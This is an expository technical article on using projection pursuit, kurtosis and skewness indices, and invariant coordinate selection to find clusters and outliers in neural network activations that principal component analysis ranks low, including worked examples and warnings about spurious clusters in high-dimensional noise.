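# Finding clusters and outliers in neural network activations that principal components miss

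## What principal components measure and what projection pursuit looks for

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The list that one layer computes for one input is called an activation. Language models take their input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute one activation per token at every layer. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Researchers often take activations from the residual stream.

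An activation of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, so ten thousand tokens give a cloud of ten thousand points. Two separate clumps in the cloud may correspond to two kinds of text, and a few stray points may be inputs that the network handles unusually. Nobody can see a cloud in thousands of dimensions, so people project it onto one or two directions. A direction is a list of $d$ weights $a$ whose squares add up to one, and projecting onto it replaces each activation $x$ with the weighted sum $a^\top x = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d$. The resulting numbers can be plotted as a histogram, or as a scatterplot if there are two directions at right angles. There are infinitely many directions, so the main problem is choosing which ones to use.

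### Choosing by variance

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method, chooses the direction along which the data spread out most. Centre the cloud at the origin and write $S$ for its covariance matrix, the $d \times d$ table of how the coordinates vary together. The variance along $a$ is $a^\top S a$, and the first principal component, PC1, solves

$$\max_a \; a^\top S a \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^\top a = 1.$$

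PC1 is the eigenvector of $S$ with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the variance along it. Each later component has the greatest variance among directions orthogonal to all earlier ones. The first $k$ components also give the $k$-dimensional summary that reconstructs the original points with the least squared error. Linear algebra gives the components directly, with no search or starting point to choose, which largely explains why people run PCA first.

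That objective doesn't take clusters into account, though. For example, two thin parallel strips of points might run left to right, centered at heights +2 and −2. If the points in each strip have a standard deviation of 10 along its length and 0.5 across its thickness, the variance of all the points together is 100 horizontally and 4.25 vertically. PC1 is therefore horizontal and captures 96% of the variance, but the two strips overlap in its histogram and form a single hump. The gap between them shows only along PC2, which captures the remaining 4%.

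In two dimensions this does no harm, because an analyst can plot both components. In four thousand dimensions, an analyst who plots the first three components may never reach the one with the gap. The direction that separates the clusters may not even be a component. If a hundred directions have about the same variance, the eigenvectors that PCA returns for the space they span are close to arbitrary, and the separating direction will usually lie at an angle to all of them.

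Stuetzle, in the encyclopedia entry *Projection Pursuit*, built an example of this. He took a two-dimensional data set with two clearly separated clusters, added eight variables of Gaussian noise, and rotated the ten-dimensional result at random. None of the 45 scatterplots of one coordinate against another revealed the clusters, and neither did the plot of the two largest principal components. Choosing the plane with a score that favored views with a hole in the middle did reveal them.

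### Choosing by some other measure

That different way is projection pursuit. The psychometrician and statistician Joseph Kruskal suggested the idea in 1969, and *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis* (Friedman and Tukey, 1974) named it and gave the first working implementation. Friedman and Tukey noticed that researchers rotating point clouds by hand on an interactive display tended to seek out views where many points sat very close together while the cloud as a whole stayed spread out. Their program scored each projection by multiplying its overall spread by its local density, and adjusted the direction to raise the score.

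*What is Projection Pursuit?* (Jones and Sibson, 1987) gives a general definition of projection pursuit. Let $H$ be any function that measures how interesting a set of one-dimensional data is. Applying $H$ to the data projected onto a direction $a$ gives the projection index, $I(a) = H(a^\top X)$, where $X$ holds all the data points. Projection pursuit searches numerically for directions where $I$ peaks. If $H$ is variance, the best direction is PC1, so PCA is a special case of projection pursuit in which the direction can be found algebraically, without a numerical search. The survey *Projection Pursuit* (Huber, 1985) also treats principal components as a case of projection pursuit. Jones and Sibson thought PCA useful but "something of a blunt instrument", since it works only to the extent that large variation is also structured variation.

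With other indices the procedure is a loop:

1. Choose an index.
2. Starting from some direction, adjust it until the index stops rising.
3. Remove the structure that this direction shows.
4. Search again, until no direction scores much above what structureless data would give.

Removing a structure once it has been found can reveal others that it hid. Friedman and Stuetzle (1981), in *Projection Pursuit Methods for Data Analysis*, motivated this step with a response that is the product of two variables, $Y = X_1X_2$ plus noise. With $Z_a = X_1 + X_2$ and $Z_b = X_1 - X_2$, the product equals $(Z_a^2 - Z_b^2)/4$. In a plot of $Y$ against $Z_a$, the variation due to $Z_b$ obscures the parabola, and in a plot against $Z_b$, the variation due to $Z_a$ does the same. Subtracting the part of $Y$ that depends on one of these variables makes its relationship with the other clear. For clusters, the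 equivalent step is to split the data and examine each cluster separately, which Friedman and Tukey called isolation.

The index usually has several local peaks, which Jones and Sibson considered an advantage because each may give a different useful view of the data. They ran the search on six measurements of 74 flea-beetles from three species, without using the species labels. Searches for a single direction, started from different principal axes, each tended to separate one species from the other two. Another peak suggested two possible outliers, and another showed nothing of interest. When they searched for a plane instead, starting from the first two principal components, the index rose from 0.90 to 2.53 and the beetles fell into three clumps that matched the species. This plane was very close to the one found by canonical variates analysis, which uses the labels. The beetles are an easy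 case, since PCA already gave reasonable views of them, but they show that the search can find real groups without labels.

### Why distance from a Gaussian

Friedman and Tukey designed their index to find clusters, and Jones and Sibson later worked out what it measured. If $f$ is the density of the projected data, the local-density part of the index estimates $\int f(z)^2\,dz$, up to a constant. Among densities with mean 0 and variance 1, that integral is smallest for a parabola that drops to zero at $\pm\sqrt{5}$, so the index measured departure from a parabola, which nobody had intended. Replacing the integral with $\int f \log f$, the negative of the entropy, moves the minimum to the Gaussian. Jones and Sibson proposed this index, as Huber had independently. It changed the approach to defining the Gaussian as uninteresting and looking for the projections whose densities are furthest from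 it.

Stuetzle gives two reasons for that choice. First, a Gaussian cloud has Gaussian projections in every direction and is completely described by its mean and covariance, so once PCA has summarised the covariance there is nothing left to find. Second, Diaconis and Freedman proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (1984) that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, even when the data are not, if nearly all the points have about the same length and nearly all pairs of points are close to perpendicular. Their theorem concerns a limit. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions for a fixed number of points and dimensions.

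The theorem holds because the projection of a fixed point $x_i$ onto a random direction is very nearly a Gaussian random number with variance $|x_i|^2/d$. Points of equal length have projections with the same variance, and perpendicular points have nearly independent projections. The histogram over all the points therefore looks like a large sample from a single Gaussian.

This has a practical side. Suppose two clumps in 4,096 dimensions lie ten standard deviations apart. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the line that joins them, so in its histogram the clumps lie about 0.16 standard deviations apart, which no eye or test on a modest sample would pick up. Random looking is hopeless, and a direction that does look non-Gaussian is unusual enough to deserve attention. (Only up to a point: with many dimensions and few samples a search can find strikingly non-Gaussian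 projections even in pure Gaussian noise, the subject of *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (2018).)

Activations may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. If one direction has most of the variance, the points are far from perpendicular, and a random projection will mostly reproduce the shape of the data along that direction.

In the discussion printed with Jones and Sibson's paper, the statistician John Gower largely accepted the Gaussian as a baseline but asked why a uniform distribution, or any other with a single peak, should count as more interesting. He also pointed out that the one direction that separated all three beetle species at once had a poor score. Jones and Sibson explained that a two-to-one split of the data is further from Gaussian than an even three-way split, so the search separates clusters one at a time. Gower's view that different patterns may need different indices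 seems right, and it means that a failed search with one index is weak evidence that the data have no structure.

### Whitening, skewness and kurtosis

An index that measures shape should not respond to scale, so the usual first step is whitening, which statisticians in the 1980s called sphering. Whitening multiplies the centred data by $S^{-1/2}$, which amounts to dividing each principal component by its standard deviation. Every direction then has variance 1, so PCA can no longer rank them. In the two-strip example, whitening shrinks the length by a factor of 10 but the height by only about 2, which makes the gap as prominent as any other feature.

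Gower listed several problems with whitening. The covariance matrix $S$ is sensitive to outliers and to the proportions of the clusters. Dividing by small standard deviations exaggerates distances in dimensions that previously hardly mattered, and the inflated noise may scatter clusters that were compact. $S$ may also be close to singular. With fewer activations than dimensions it is exactly singular, and $S^{-1/2}$ does not exist.

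Jones and Sibson had in mind data with up to about twenty variables. For more, they suggested running PCA first and discarding the small components. This is sensible numerically, but for activations with thousands of coordinates it discards the low-variance directions, which were the reason for using projection pursuit instead of PCA. Anyone searching a large network's activations has to decide how many components to keep, and that number limits what the search can find.

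After whitening, the simplest measures of shape are moments. For a projection $z$ with mean 0 and variance 1,

$$\text{skewness} = \mathbb{E}[z^3], \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}[z^4] - 3.$$

Skewness and excess kurtosis are both zero for a Gaussian. Skewness measures lopsidedness. Excess kurtosis is positive when the tails are heavy and negative when the data form two balanced clusters. Two tight, equal clusters at +1 and −1 give −2, the lowest possible value. Jones and Sibson combined the two measures into one index, $(\text{skewness}^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{kurtosis}^2)/12$, which approximates the entropy index when the data are close to Gaussian and takes much less computation.

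The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to extreme points. A single point at $z = 10$ among ten thousand raises it by about 1. Searching for high kurtosis therefore tends to find outliers, while searching for low kurtosis tends to find even splits between two groups. Excess kurtosis passes through zero at some proportion between an even split and a tiny, distant minority, and at that proportion only skewness can reveal the two groups.

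### Two relatives

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each data point is a mixture $x = Ms$ of hidden sources $s$ that vary independently of one another. Once the data are whitened, ICA only has to find a rotation. A sum of independent sources is generally closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves, as the central limit theorem suggests, so ICA rotates the axes until the coordinates are as non-Gaussian as possible. Ideally, each axis then picks out one source. Standard ICA returns as many directions as the whitened data have dimensions, whereas projection pursuit can stop after one good direction. The theory allows at most one Gaussian source, so if half the dimensions contain Gaussian noise, the directions ICA returns for that half are arbitrary.

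A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are dimensions, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of only a few of them. A direction used on one token in a thousand has a very heavy-tailed distribution of weights, so training an SAE is also a search for a kind of non-Gaussian structure. But the training objective includes squared reconstruction error, which PCA also minimizes, so leaving out a direction that accounts for very little variance increases that error very little.

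### Local structure and behaviour

PCA can miss structure that shows in only a few directions or exists among only some of the inputs. The term subset-local structure covers both kinds. In Stuetzle's ten-dimensional cloud, every point belongs to a cluster, but the clusters show in only a few directions. Stuetzle also describes six measurements taken on 100 genuine and 100 forged Swiss banknotes, where some of the structure exists only among the forgeries. The first two principal components are enough to separate the genuine notes clearly from the forgeries. Projection pursuit, also without labels, suggested that the forgeries fall into two distinct groups, which the principal component plot had not made apparent. A language model could have both kinds of structure at once. For example, a few dozen unusual prompts might stand apart from millions of others along a single low-variance direction.

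Finding such a group does not establish that the network uses it. A direction can be "behaviour-relevant" in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, knowing where an activation lies along the direction helps to predict what the model will do. In the stronger sense, changing the activation along that direction and then running the rest of the network changes what the model does. A direction might be relevant only in the weaker sense if, for example, it tracks whether a text is in French, and so predicts French output, but the later layers get this information from somewhere else. Tests of the stronger sense can mislead, because pushing an activation far outside its natural range may disrupt the output whatever the direction.

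The variance along a direction, and how far the distribution along it is from a Gaussian, need not reflect the direction's effect on the network's behaviour. Suppose a later layer takes a weighted sum of the activation, with weights $w$. Moving the activation a distance $t$ along $a$ changes that sum by $t\,w^\top a$, and $w^\top a$ can be large for a direction with tiny variance or zero for one with enormous variance. PCA, projection pursuit and ICA do not use $w$.

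How often this happens in trained networks is an empirical question. Do their activations contain clusters or outliers that the leading principal components leave out? Can these methods find them without also reporting structure that Gaussian noise would have produced? When the methods find real structure, does it predict or affect the model's behavior?

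## A small cluster that principal components rank low

Suppose we have 100,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each. Along one direction, 99% of them follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1,000 follow a Gaussian with mean 6 and the same standard deviation. These might come from prompts in a rare language. In every direction perpendicular to this one, the two groups have identical Gaussian distributions.

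A histogram along the right direction clearly shows the small group. A cut at 3.8 would misclassify about 7 of the 99,000 ordinary activations and about 14 of the 1,000 unusual ones. Finding that direction is hard without knowing which activations belong to which group.

### The variance and kurtosis of the mixture

Write the coordinate along this direction as $y = \delta b + z$. Here $\delta$ is the size of the shift, $b$ equals 1 for a share $p$ of the inputs and 0 for the rest, and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The variances of independent quantities add up, and $b$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so

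$$\text{variance} = 1 + p(1-p)\delta^2.$$

For the kurtosis, the convenient quantity is the fourth cumulant, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, minus three times the squared variance. Fourth cumulants of independent quantities also add up, and the Gaussian's is zero, so only $b$ contributes. Its average fourth power is $p(1-p)[1-3p(1-p)]$. Subtracting $3p^2(1-p)^2$ leaves $p(1-p)[1-6p(1-p)]$. Stretching $b$ by $\delta$ multiplies this by $\delta^4$, and dividing by the squared variance gives

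$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{p(1-p)\,[1-6p(1-p)]\,\delta^4}{\left(1+p(1-p)\delta^2\right)^2}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 6$, the variance is about 1.36 and the excess kurtosis about 6.6. The cluster barely widens the distribution because it has so few points, but it greatly raises the kurtosis, which depends on fourth powers. After rescaling to variance 1, the cluster lies 5.1 standard deviations from the mean, and $5.1^4$ is about 677. The average fourth power over all the activations is 9.6, and the thousand activations in the cluster contribute 7.9 of it.

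Now suppose 100 of the other directions have variance 100 and the rest have variance 1. PCA ranks the cluster's direction 101st, with about 0.01% of the total variance. To match the variance of the top hundred, the cluster would have to lie 100 standard deviations away, since $0.0099 \times 100^2 = 99$. A search for high kurtosis doesn't pick out those hundred directions, because they are Gaussian. The cluster's direction is then the only peak in kurtosis, provided there are enough activations to keep chance peaks in the noise below it.

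The kurtosis search's signal weakens quickly as the cluster moves closer. At $\delta = 3$, the excess kurtosis is only 0.64, a tenth of its value at $\delta = 6$.

### Larger clusters and the blind spot

The effect of the cluster's size is less obvious. The formulas give the values below when $\delta$ is fixed at 6. Applying the same argument to third powers gives the skewness, which is $p(1-p)(1-2p)\delta^3$ divided by the variance to the power 3/2.

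| Share of inputs in the cluster | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.04 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 1% | 1.36 | 1.33 | 6.56 |
| 5% | 2.71 | 2.07 | 5.99 |
| 10% | 4.24 | 1.78 | 2.98 |
| 21.1% | 7.00 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 30% | 8.56 | 0.72 | −0.97 |
| 50% | 10.00 | 0 | −1.62 |

For an even split the excess kurtosis is about −1.6, so a program that looks only for high kurtosis would rank this direction below every Gaussian one. Peña, Prieto and Viladomat (2010), in *Eigenvectors of a kurtosis matrix as interesting directions to reveal cluster structure*, explain why the kurtosis is so low. Kurtosis measures how much the squared distances from the mean vary in data scaled to variance 1. When two clusters are equal in size and well separated, every point is roughly the same distance from the mean, so those distances hardly vary.

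An analyst who has not yet found the cluster doesn't know its size, and so doesn't know whether to look for high or low kurtosis. Peña and Prieto (2001) therefore find both the directions that maximise the kurtosis of the projected data and the directions that minimise it. Along each direction, they sort the projected points and look for unusually large gaps between neighbours, which mark the boundaries between groups. They then combine the groupings from all the directions.

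For two Gaussian groups with the same covariance, a short formula shows why these extremes are the right places to look. Whiten the data, and let $\varphi$ be the vector that joins the two group means afterwards. The excess kurtosis along a unit direction $a$ is

$$p(1-p)\,[1-6p(1-p)]\,(a^\top\varphi)^4.$$

The size of the cluster determines the sign of the excess kurtosis, and for a given cluster, the magnitude depends only on the angle between $a$ and $\varphi$. The kurtosis therefore reaches its maximum or minimum exactly along $\varphi$. This direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, which best separates the two groups relative to the spread within them. The kurtosis search finds it without the labels that Fisher's method needs.

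The fourth power also makes the peak narrow. A direction 60 degrees from $\varphi$ has a sixteenth of the kurtosis along $\varphi$. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions, with a typical cosine of 1/64, has about one 17-millionth. The gradient is therefore almost zero at a random starting direction, so the choice of starting points matters a great deal.

Searching for both extremes of kurtosis does not help at one cluster size. The bracket $1-6p(1-p)$ is zero when $p = (3-\sqrt{3})/6$, or about 21.1%, so the excess kurtosis is zero in every direction, however far apart the groups are. The cluster can still be obvious in a histogram, where a fifth of the inputs, six standard deviations from the rest, form a clear second hump. At that separation, the excess kurtosis stays within about 0.55 of zero for any cluster containing between 18% and 25% of the inputs.

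Skewness is about 1.1 at kurtosis's blind spot, so it can detect the clusters that kurtosis misses there. For two groups of the same shape, skewness is zero only when the groups are equal in size, and kurtosis works well in that case. An index that combines the two measures, such as the one Jones and Sibson proposed, therefore responds to two such groups whatever their relative sizes. Work on finding clusters has nevertheless concentrated on the fourth moment, according to Borroni and De Capitani, who examine other indices in *On the use of some unconventional projection pursuit indexes*. Nobody knows how large a cluster to expect in a network's activations, so there seems little reason to rely on kurtosis alone.

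### When variance is enough

PCA can sometimes find small clusters. If the hundred directions of variance 100 were removed, the noise would have variance 1 in every direction. The cluster's direction, with variance 1.36, would then have the largest variance, and with unlimited data it would be PC1.

With limited data, chance variation can produce components that PCA ranks above the cluster's direction. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (Cui and Zhou, 2019) states the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the size of this effect. For pure noise of variance 1, when the number of dimensions $d$ and the number of samples $n$ are both large, the variances that PCA reports fill the range from $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. With 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 activations, the top of that range is about 2.7. PCA would report components with twice the variance of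 the cluster's direction, although no direction in the underlying distribution has that much variance.

Statisticians call noise of this kind with one stronger direction added a spiked covariance model. If the extra variance is $\ell$, PC1 begins to line up with the stronger direction only when $\ell > \sqrt{d/n}$, or equivalently when

$$n > \frac{d}{\ell^2}.$$

Here $\ell = 0.356$ and $d = 4{,}096$, so the threshold is about 32,000 activations. With fewer than that, PC1 is close to perpendicular to the cluster's direction and useless for finding the cluster. As the number of activations rises past the threshold, PC1 gradually gets closer to that direction. The 100,000 activations in the example give a cosine of about 0.78 between the two, which leaves the cluster 4.7 standard deviations from the rest along PC1, still easy to see. A million activations would raise the cosine to about 0.98.

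So PCA can find a 1% cluster if the noise is even and there are enough activations. Competing variance hides the cluster, and more data does not remove that variance. With the hundred strong directions back in place, PCA ranks the cluster's direction 101st even in a larger sample. Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023) similarly state in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals* that PCA works very well when the uninteresting directions have much less variance than the interesting ones, but has difficulty when the uninteresting directions are Gaussian with comparable variance.

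In real data, the components that separate groups can rank high or low. Jolliffe's textbook on PCA (2002) describes a dataset of 19 measurements on each of 40 aphids. The first two components separate the insects into four groups, probably four species, which no single measurement could readily tell apart. The book also describes a study of satellite images in seven spectral bands, in which the last component held less than 0.1% of the variation but was important for telling types of land cover apart.

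Cui and Zhou set out to show the advantages of projection pursuit, but found a case where PCA did better. They compared PCA with an entropy-based search on seven tables of gene activity in single cells and coloured the plots by known cell type. PCA kept cells of the same type closer together. They judged this by eye and used only one index, so the result is only weak evidence against projection pursuit in general. But it fits the calculation, because if cell types differ in the activity of many genes at once, those differences may well be among the largest sources of variance.

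Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, worked out the general rule for two Gaussian groups. Let the groups have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariance of all the data together is

$$\Sigma + p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_2)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top,$$

which is the variance formula above extended to many dimensions. If the $k$th principal component has direction $\alpha_k$ and variance $\lambda_k$, the separation it gives between the groups increases with

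$$\theta_k = \frac{[\alpha_k^\top(\mu_1-\mu_2)]^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

In the worked example, $\theta$ is zero for the first hundred components and $36/1.36$, or about 26.5, for the 101st. The variance is in the denominator, so for a given distance between the means, a component with more variance separates the groups less well. To illustrate this, Chang generated a data set in which the components with the largest and the smallest variance held the information about the groups, so keeping only the leading components would have discarded part of it.

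Chang's rule explains why the usual practice fails but does not provide a replacement, because calculating $\theta_k$ requires the group means. Chang also found that rescaling the original variables moves the information between components, so a cluster's position in PCA's ranking depends partly on the units of measurement.

### Comparing two measures of spread

Tyler, Critchley and colleagues (2009), in *Invariant co-ordinate selection*, proposed a method that compares two scatter matrices, needs no labels and does not depend on the units. A scatter matrix is any matrix that describes the spread of a cloud and changes in the same way as the covariance matrix when the data is stretched or rotated. All scatter matrices of a Gaussian cloud, or any other cloud with elliptical contours, are proportional to each other. If the ratio between the spreads given by two scatter matrices varies with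 direction, the cloud has some other kind of structure.

A common choice is to compare the ordinary covariance matrix with a version that gives distant points more weight,

$$\text{COV}_4 = \frac{1}{d+2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[r^2\,(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $r$ is the distance of $x$ from it after whitening. As Radojicic and Nordhausen (2020), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, describe it, the calculation amounts to whitening the data and then running PCA with this weighted matrix. The same calculation is also an early form of ICA. Like PCA, it needs no numerical search and no starting point.

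In the worked example, every Gaussian direction has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and the cluster's direction has an eigenvalue of 1 plus its excess kurtosis divided by $d+2$. That eigenvalue is 1.55 in ten dimensions, which stands out, but only 1.0016 in 4,096 dimensions, because the weights $r^2$ add up contributions from every dimension and one unusual coordinate has little influence on the sum.

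Peña and colleagues found this disadvantage in simulations with far fewer dimensions. With two groups in 30 dimensions and 3,000 points, the direct search for extreme kurtosis came within about 25 degrees of Fisher's direction, and the eigenvector method came within about 50. With 150,000 points, the angles were 5 and 9 degrees. They recommend the direct search when there are few points per dimension and the eigenvector method when there are many. Activations from a large network are closer to the first case unless the analyst reduces the dimensions beforehand.

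The method still has unusually strong theoretical support. *Invariant Coordinate Selection and Fisher Discriminant Subspace* (Becquart, Archimbaud and colleagues, 2024) restates the central theorem from Tyler and colleagues, which applies to any pair of scatter matrices and any number of groups with elliptical contours and the same within-group scatter matrix. If the group centres span $q$ dimensions, at least $d-q$ of the eigenvalues are equal. The remaining directions span the space in which the groups differ, unless one of their eigenvalues also happens to equal the common value. For two Gaussian groups and the pair of matrices above, this happens when the smaller group contains about 21% of the points, which is the same blind spot as before. For more groups, Becquart and colleagues find that the eigenvalues depend in a complicated way on the groups' sizes and positions, but they conclude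 that failures seem rare.

Different pairs of scatter matrices miss different structure, so a second pair is a reasonable check on the first. But Peña and colleagues warn that an arbitrary pair of robust matrices, which limit the influence of outliers, may not identify the clusters when the groups have different shapes. Each scatter matrix also measures spread around some centre, and *The use of a common location measure in the invariant coordinate selection* (2015) explains that the results can be counter-intuitive if one matrix uses the mean and the other a more robust centre. Using the same centre for both avoids this. *Tandem clustering with invariant coordinate selection* (2022) proposes using invariant coordinate selection instead of PCA, the usual choice, to prepare data for clustering.

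### A split among 2% of the inputs

In all these calculations, the cluster stands apart from everything else along its own direction. Structure can also exist only within a small part of the data. Suppose 98% of the activations are centred at 0 along some direction, and the other 2% split evenly between a group centred at +4 and a group centred at −4, with each of the three groups having standard deviation 1. The 2% might come from questions about one subject, with one group for questions whose correct answer is yes and the other for those whose correct answer is no.

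If a share $q$ of the inputs splits, the variance over all inputs is $1 + q\delta^2$ and the fourth cumulant is $q(1-3q)\delta^4$. With $q = 0.02$ and $\delta = 4$, the variance is 1.32 and the excess kurtosis is about 2.8. The skewness is zero because the two groups balance. PCA ranks the direction low, as before. A search for high kurtosis can find it, but the histogram has a single peak that falls away on both sides, with only a slight shoulder near +4 and −4 instead of two visible clusters. A Student's $t$ distribution with six degrees of freedom has a similar excess kurtosis of 3, and it is a smooth, heavy-tailed curve with no groups. An analyst would probably report a heavy-tailed direction and not investigate further.

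Within the 2% alone, the variance along this direction is 17 and the excess kurtosis is about −1.8, which indicates an even split. If the hundred high-variance directions mainly reflect differences between kinds of text, and the 2% are all of one kind, the variance along those directions might fall to about 1 inside the subset. The direction of the split would then be PC1 by a wide margin, and two thousand activations, fewer than there are dimensions, would be enough to recover it with a cosine similarity of about 0.94. If the hundred directions kept their variance of 100 inside the subset, PCA would miss the split there too, and only a search for low kurtosis might find it.

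Mixing the subset with the other inputs therefore reverses the sign of the excess kurtosis as well as reducing the variance. The sign changes where the factor $1-3q$ is zero, which is when a third of the inputs split and two-thirds stay at the centre. Skewness and excess kurtosis are then both exactly zero, although at $\delta = 4$ the histogram has three separate humps. Jones and Sibson's moment index would give this direction the same score as a Gaussian. This error comes from approximating entropy with moments, because the entropy itself would still differ from a Gaussian's.

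All this assumes the analyst can pick out the 2%, for instance by their subject or with a method that finds the subset first. The selection must not depend on the direction under study. Keeping only the activations above +3 or below −3 along a direction leaves two well-separated groups even in purely Gaussian data, because this removes everything in between.

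## Clusters found in pure noise

Choosing a direction to suit the points can also create clusters in Gaussian data, and nobody has to discard any points to do it.

### No more points than dimensions

Take 4,000 prompts and label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Suppose their activations have 4,096 numbers each. To make every activation land exactly on its own label, a direction $a$ has to satisfy 4,000 linear equations, $a^\top x_i = y_i$, in 4,096 unknowns. These have a solution whenever the points are in general position, which here means that no activation is a weighted sum of the others. One solution is

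$$a = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the activations and $y$ lists the labels. The histogram along $a$ has one spike at −1, another at +1 and nothing in between. There are $2^{4000}$ ways to label the prompts, and each has a direction like this.

If the activations are Gaussian noise with variance 1, the squared length of $a$ averages $n/(d-n-1)$, or about 42. Rescaling $a$ to length 1 therefore puts the spikes at about ±0.15. New noise points projected onto the same direction have a standard deviation of 1, so they scatter far beyond both spikes. The original points have a variance of only 0.024 along that direction, so false clusters of this kind lie among the low-variance directions, where someone looking for structure that PCA missed would search.

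Whitening makes the problem worse. If there are at most $d+1$ points in general position, centring the data and whitening it within the space the points span leaves every pair of points the same distance apart, whatever the original data. The whitened data therefore contains no information about clusters, and every even split looks as good as any other.

In *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) prove a version of this for searches that minimise kurtosis. If the number of samples $n$ is even and the data contain at least $n-1$ dimensions of pure Gaussian noise, then some direction within the noise has a sample excess kurtosis of exactly −2, the lowest possible value, even though its true excess kurtosis is zero. A real pair of clusters with any thickness has a higher excess kurtosis, so the search ranks the noise direction above it.

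With more points than dimensions, the perfect spikes disappear, but a cut can still separate arbitrary labels. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, recount the classical result that the threshold for this is two points per dimension. With 8,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, there is about a 98% chance that some cut through the origin perfectly separates randomly assigned labels.

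### A million samples

Now take a million samples of whitened Gaussian noise, and point the direction at one of them, $a = x_1/|x_1|$. The length of $x_1$ is about $\sqrt{d}$, so in 4,096 dimensions it lands 64 standard deviations from the mean. The other samples are independent of $x_1$ and follow a standard Gaussian along $a$. The fourth power of that one value, averaged over all $n$ samples, gives

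$$\text{excess kurtosis} \approx \frac{(\sqrt{d})^4}{n} = \frac{d^2}{n}.$$

That is roughly 17 for $d = 4{,}096$ and 0.6 for $d = 768$. The 1% cluster from the previous section has an excess kurtosis of about 6.6. A search for high kurtosis in 4,096 dimensions would therefore return a noise direction rather than the cluster until it had about 2.6 million samples. In 768 dimensions, 90,000 samples would be enough.

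Every sample produces a false peak like this one, and the samples are nearly perpendicular to one another, so ICA with a kurtosis score could fill most of its 4,096 directions with false peaks.

An analyst would probably recognise a single stray point as an artefact, but groups can also appear in pure noise. When the data are projected onto the average of any $m$ samples, those samples land about $\sqrt{d/m}$ standard deviations out, with the usual spread of 1. Any 100 samples therefore form a cluster about 6.4 standard deviations from everything else, although a million Gaussian values would normally include fewer than one beyond 5. Collecting more data doesn't prevent this, because the formula doesn't depend on the total number of samples. A kurtosis search would favour single-sample peaks over such a group, whose excess kurtosis is only about 0.17. But someone who starts with 100 interesting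 prompts and projects onto their average activation will see a cluster whether or not the prompts have anything in common.

Skewness is much safer here than indices that use a higher power of the projected data, because single samples affect it less. A direction pointing at one sample has a skewness of $d^{3/2}/n$, or 0.26 for a million samples, while the real 1% cluster has a skewness of 1.3.

Grozavescu and Girolami prove an upper bound for kurtosis that matches the calculation. For data with Gaussian-like tails, sample kurtosis differs from true kurtosis by at most order $\sqrt{d/n} + d^2/n$ in all directions at once, ignoring logarithms. Clipping the projected values at a threshold proportional to $\sqrt{\log n}$, about 10 standard deviations for a million samples of noise, removes the $d^2/n$ term. It also limits the influence of real outliers, which may be what the analyst wants to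 find. Clipping is less necessary in searches for low kurtosis, because one distant point can only raise the fourth moment.

### What noise can look like

Bickel, Kur and Nadler proved the general result in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*. They asked which distributions one can approximate by choosing a projection of pure Gaussian noise, as the dimension $d$ and the number of samples $n$ both grow. The answer depends on the ratio $\gamma = d/n$. The table follows the summary in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions* (Zhang, Ye and Wang, 2023).

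| Dimensions per sample | Distributions that some projection of the noise can approximate |
|---|---|
| $\gamma \to \infty$ | Any distribution |
| $1 < \gamma < \infty$ | Any with mean 0 and variance below $\gamma - 1$; none with variance above $(\sqrt{\gamma}+1)^2$ |
| $0 < \gamma < 1$ | Mixtures in which a share $\gamma/L$ of the points has any shape with mean 0 and variance below $L-1$, for any $L > 1$, and the rest are Gaussian; none whose cumulative curve differs from the Gaussian's by more than a constant times $\sqrt{\gamma\log(1/\gamma)}$ |
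| $\gamma \to 0$ | Only the Gaussian |
| Any finite $\gamma > 0$, using only a few coordinates | Only the Gaussian |

The limits on variance come from the same linear equations as before. To place $m$ chosen samples at values with variance $v$, the direction needs a component of squared length about $mv/(d-m)$. The direction has unit length, so this must be less than 1, and a component perpendicular to the chosen samples makes up the rest. Setting $m = n$ gives the limit $v < \gamma - 1$, and setting $m = d/L$ gives $v < L-1$. For example, with 10,000 samples in 4,096 dimensions and $L = 5$, a direction can put about 800 samples into two narrow spikes at ±1.9 and leave the others looking Gaussian.

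One remedy, suggested by the last row, is to allow only directions that use a small fraction of the coordinates. That helps if the structure lines up with individual neurons, but it would miss a cluster whose direction is spread over thousands of coordinates.

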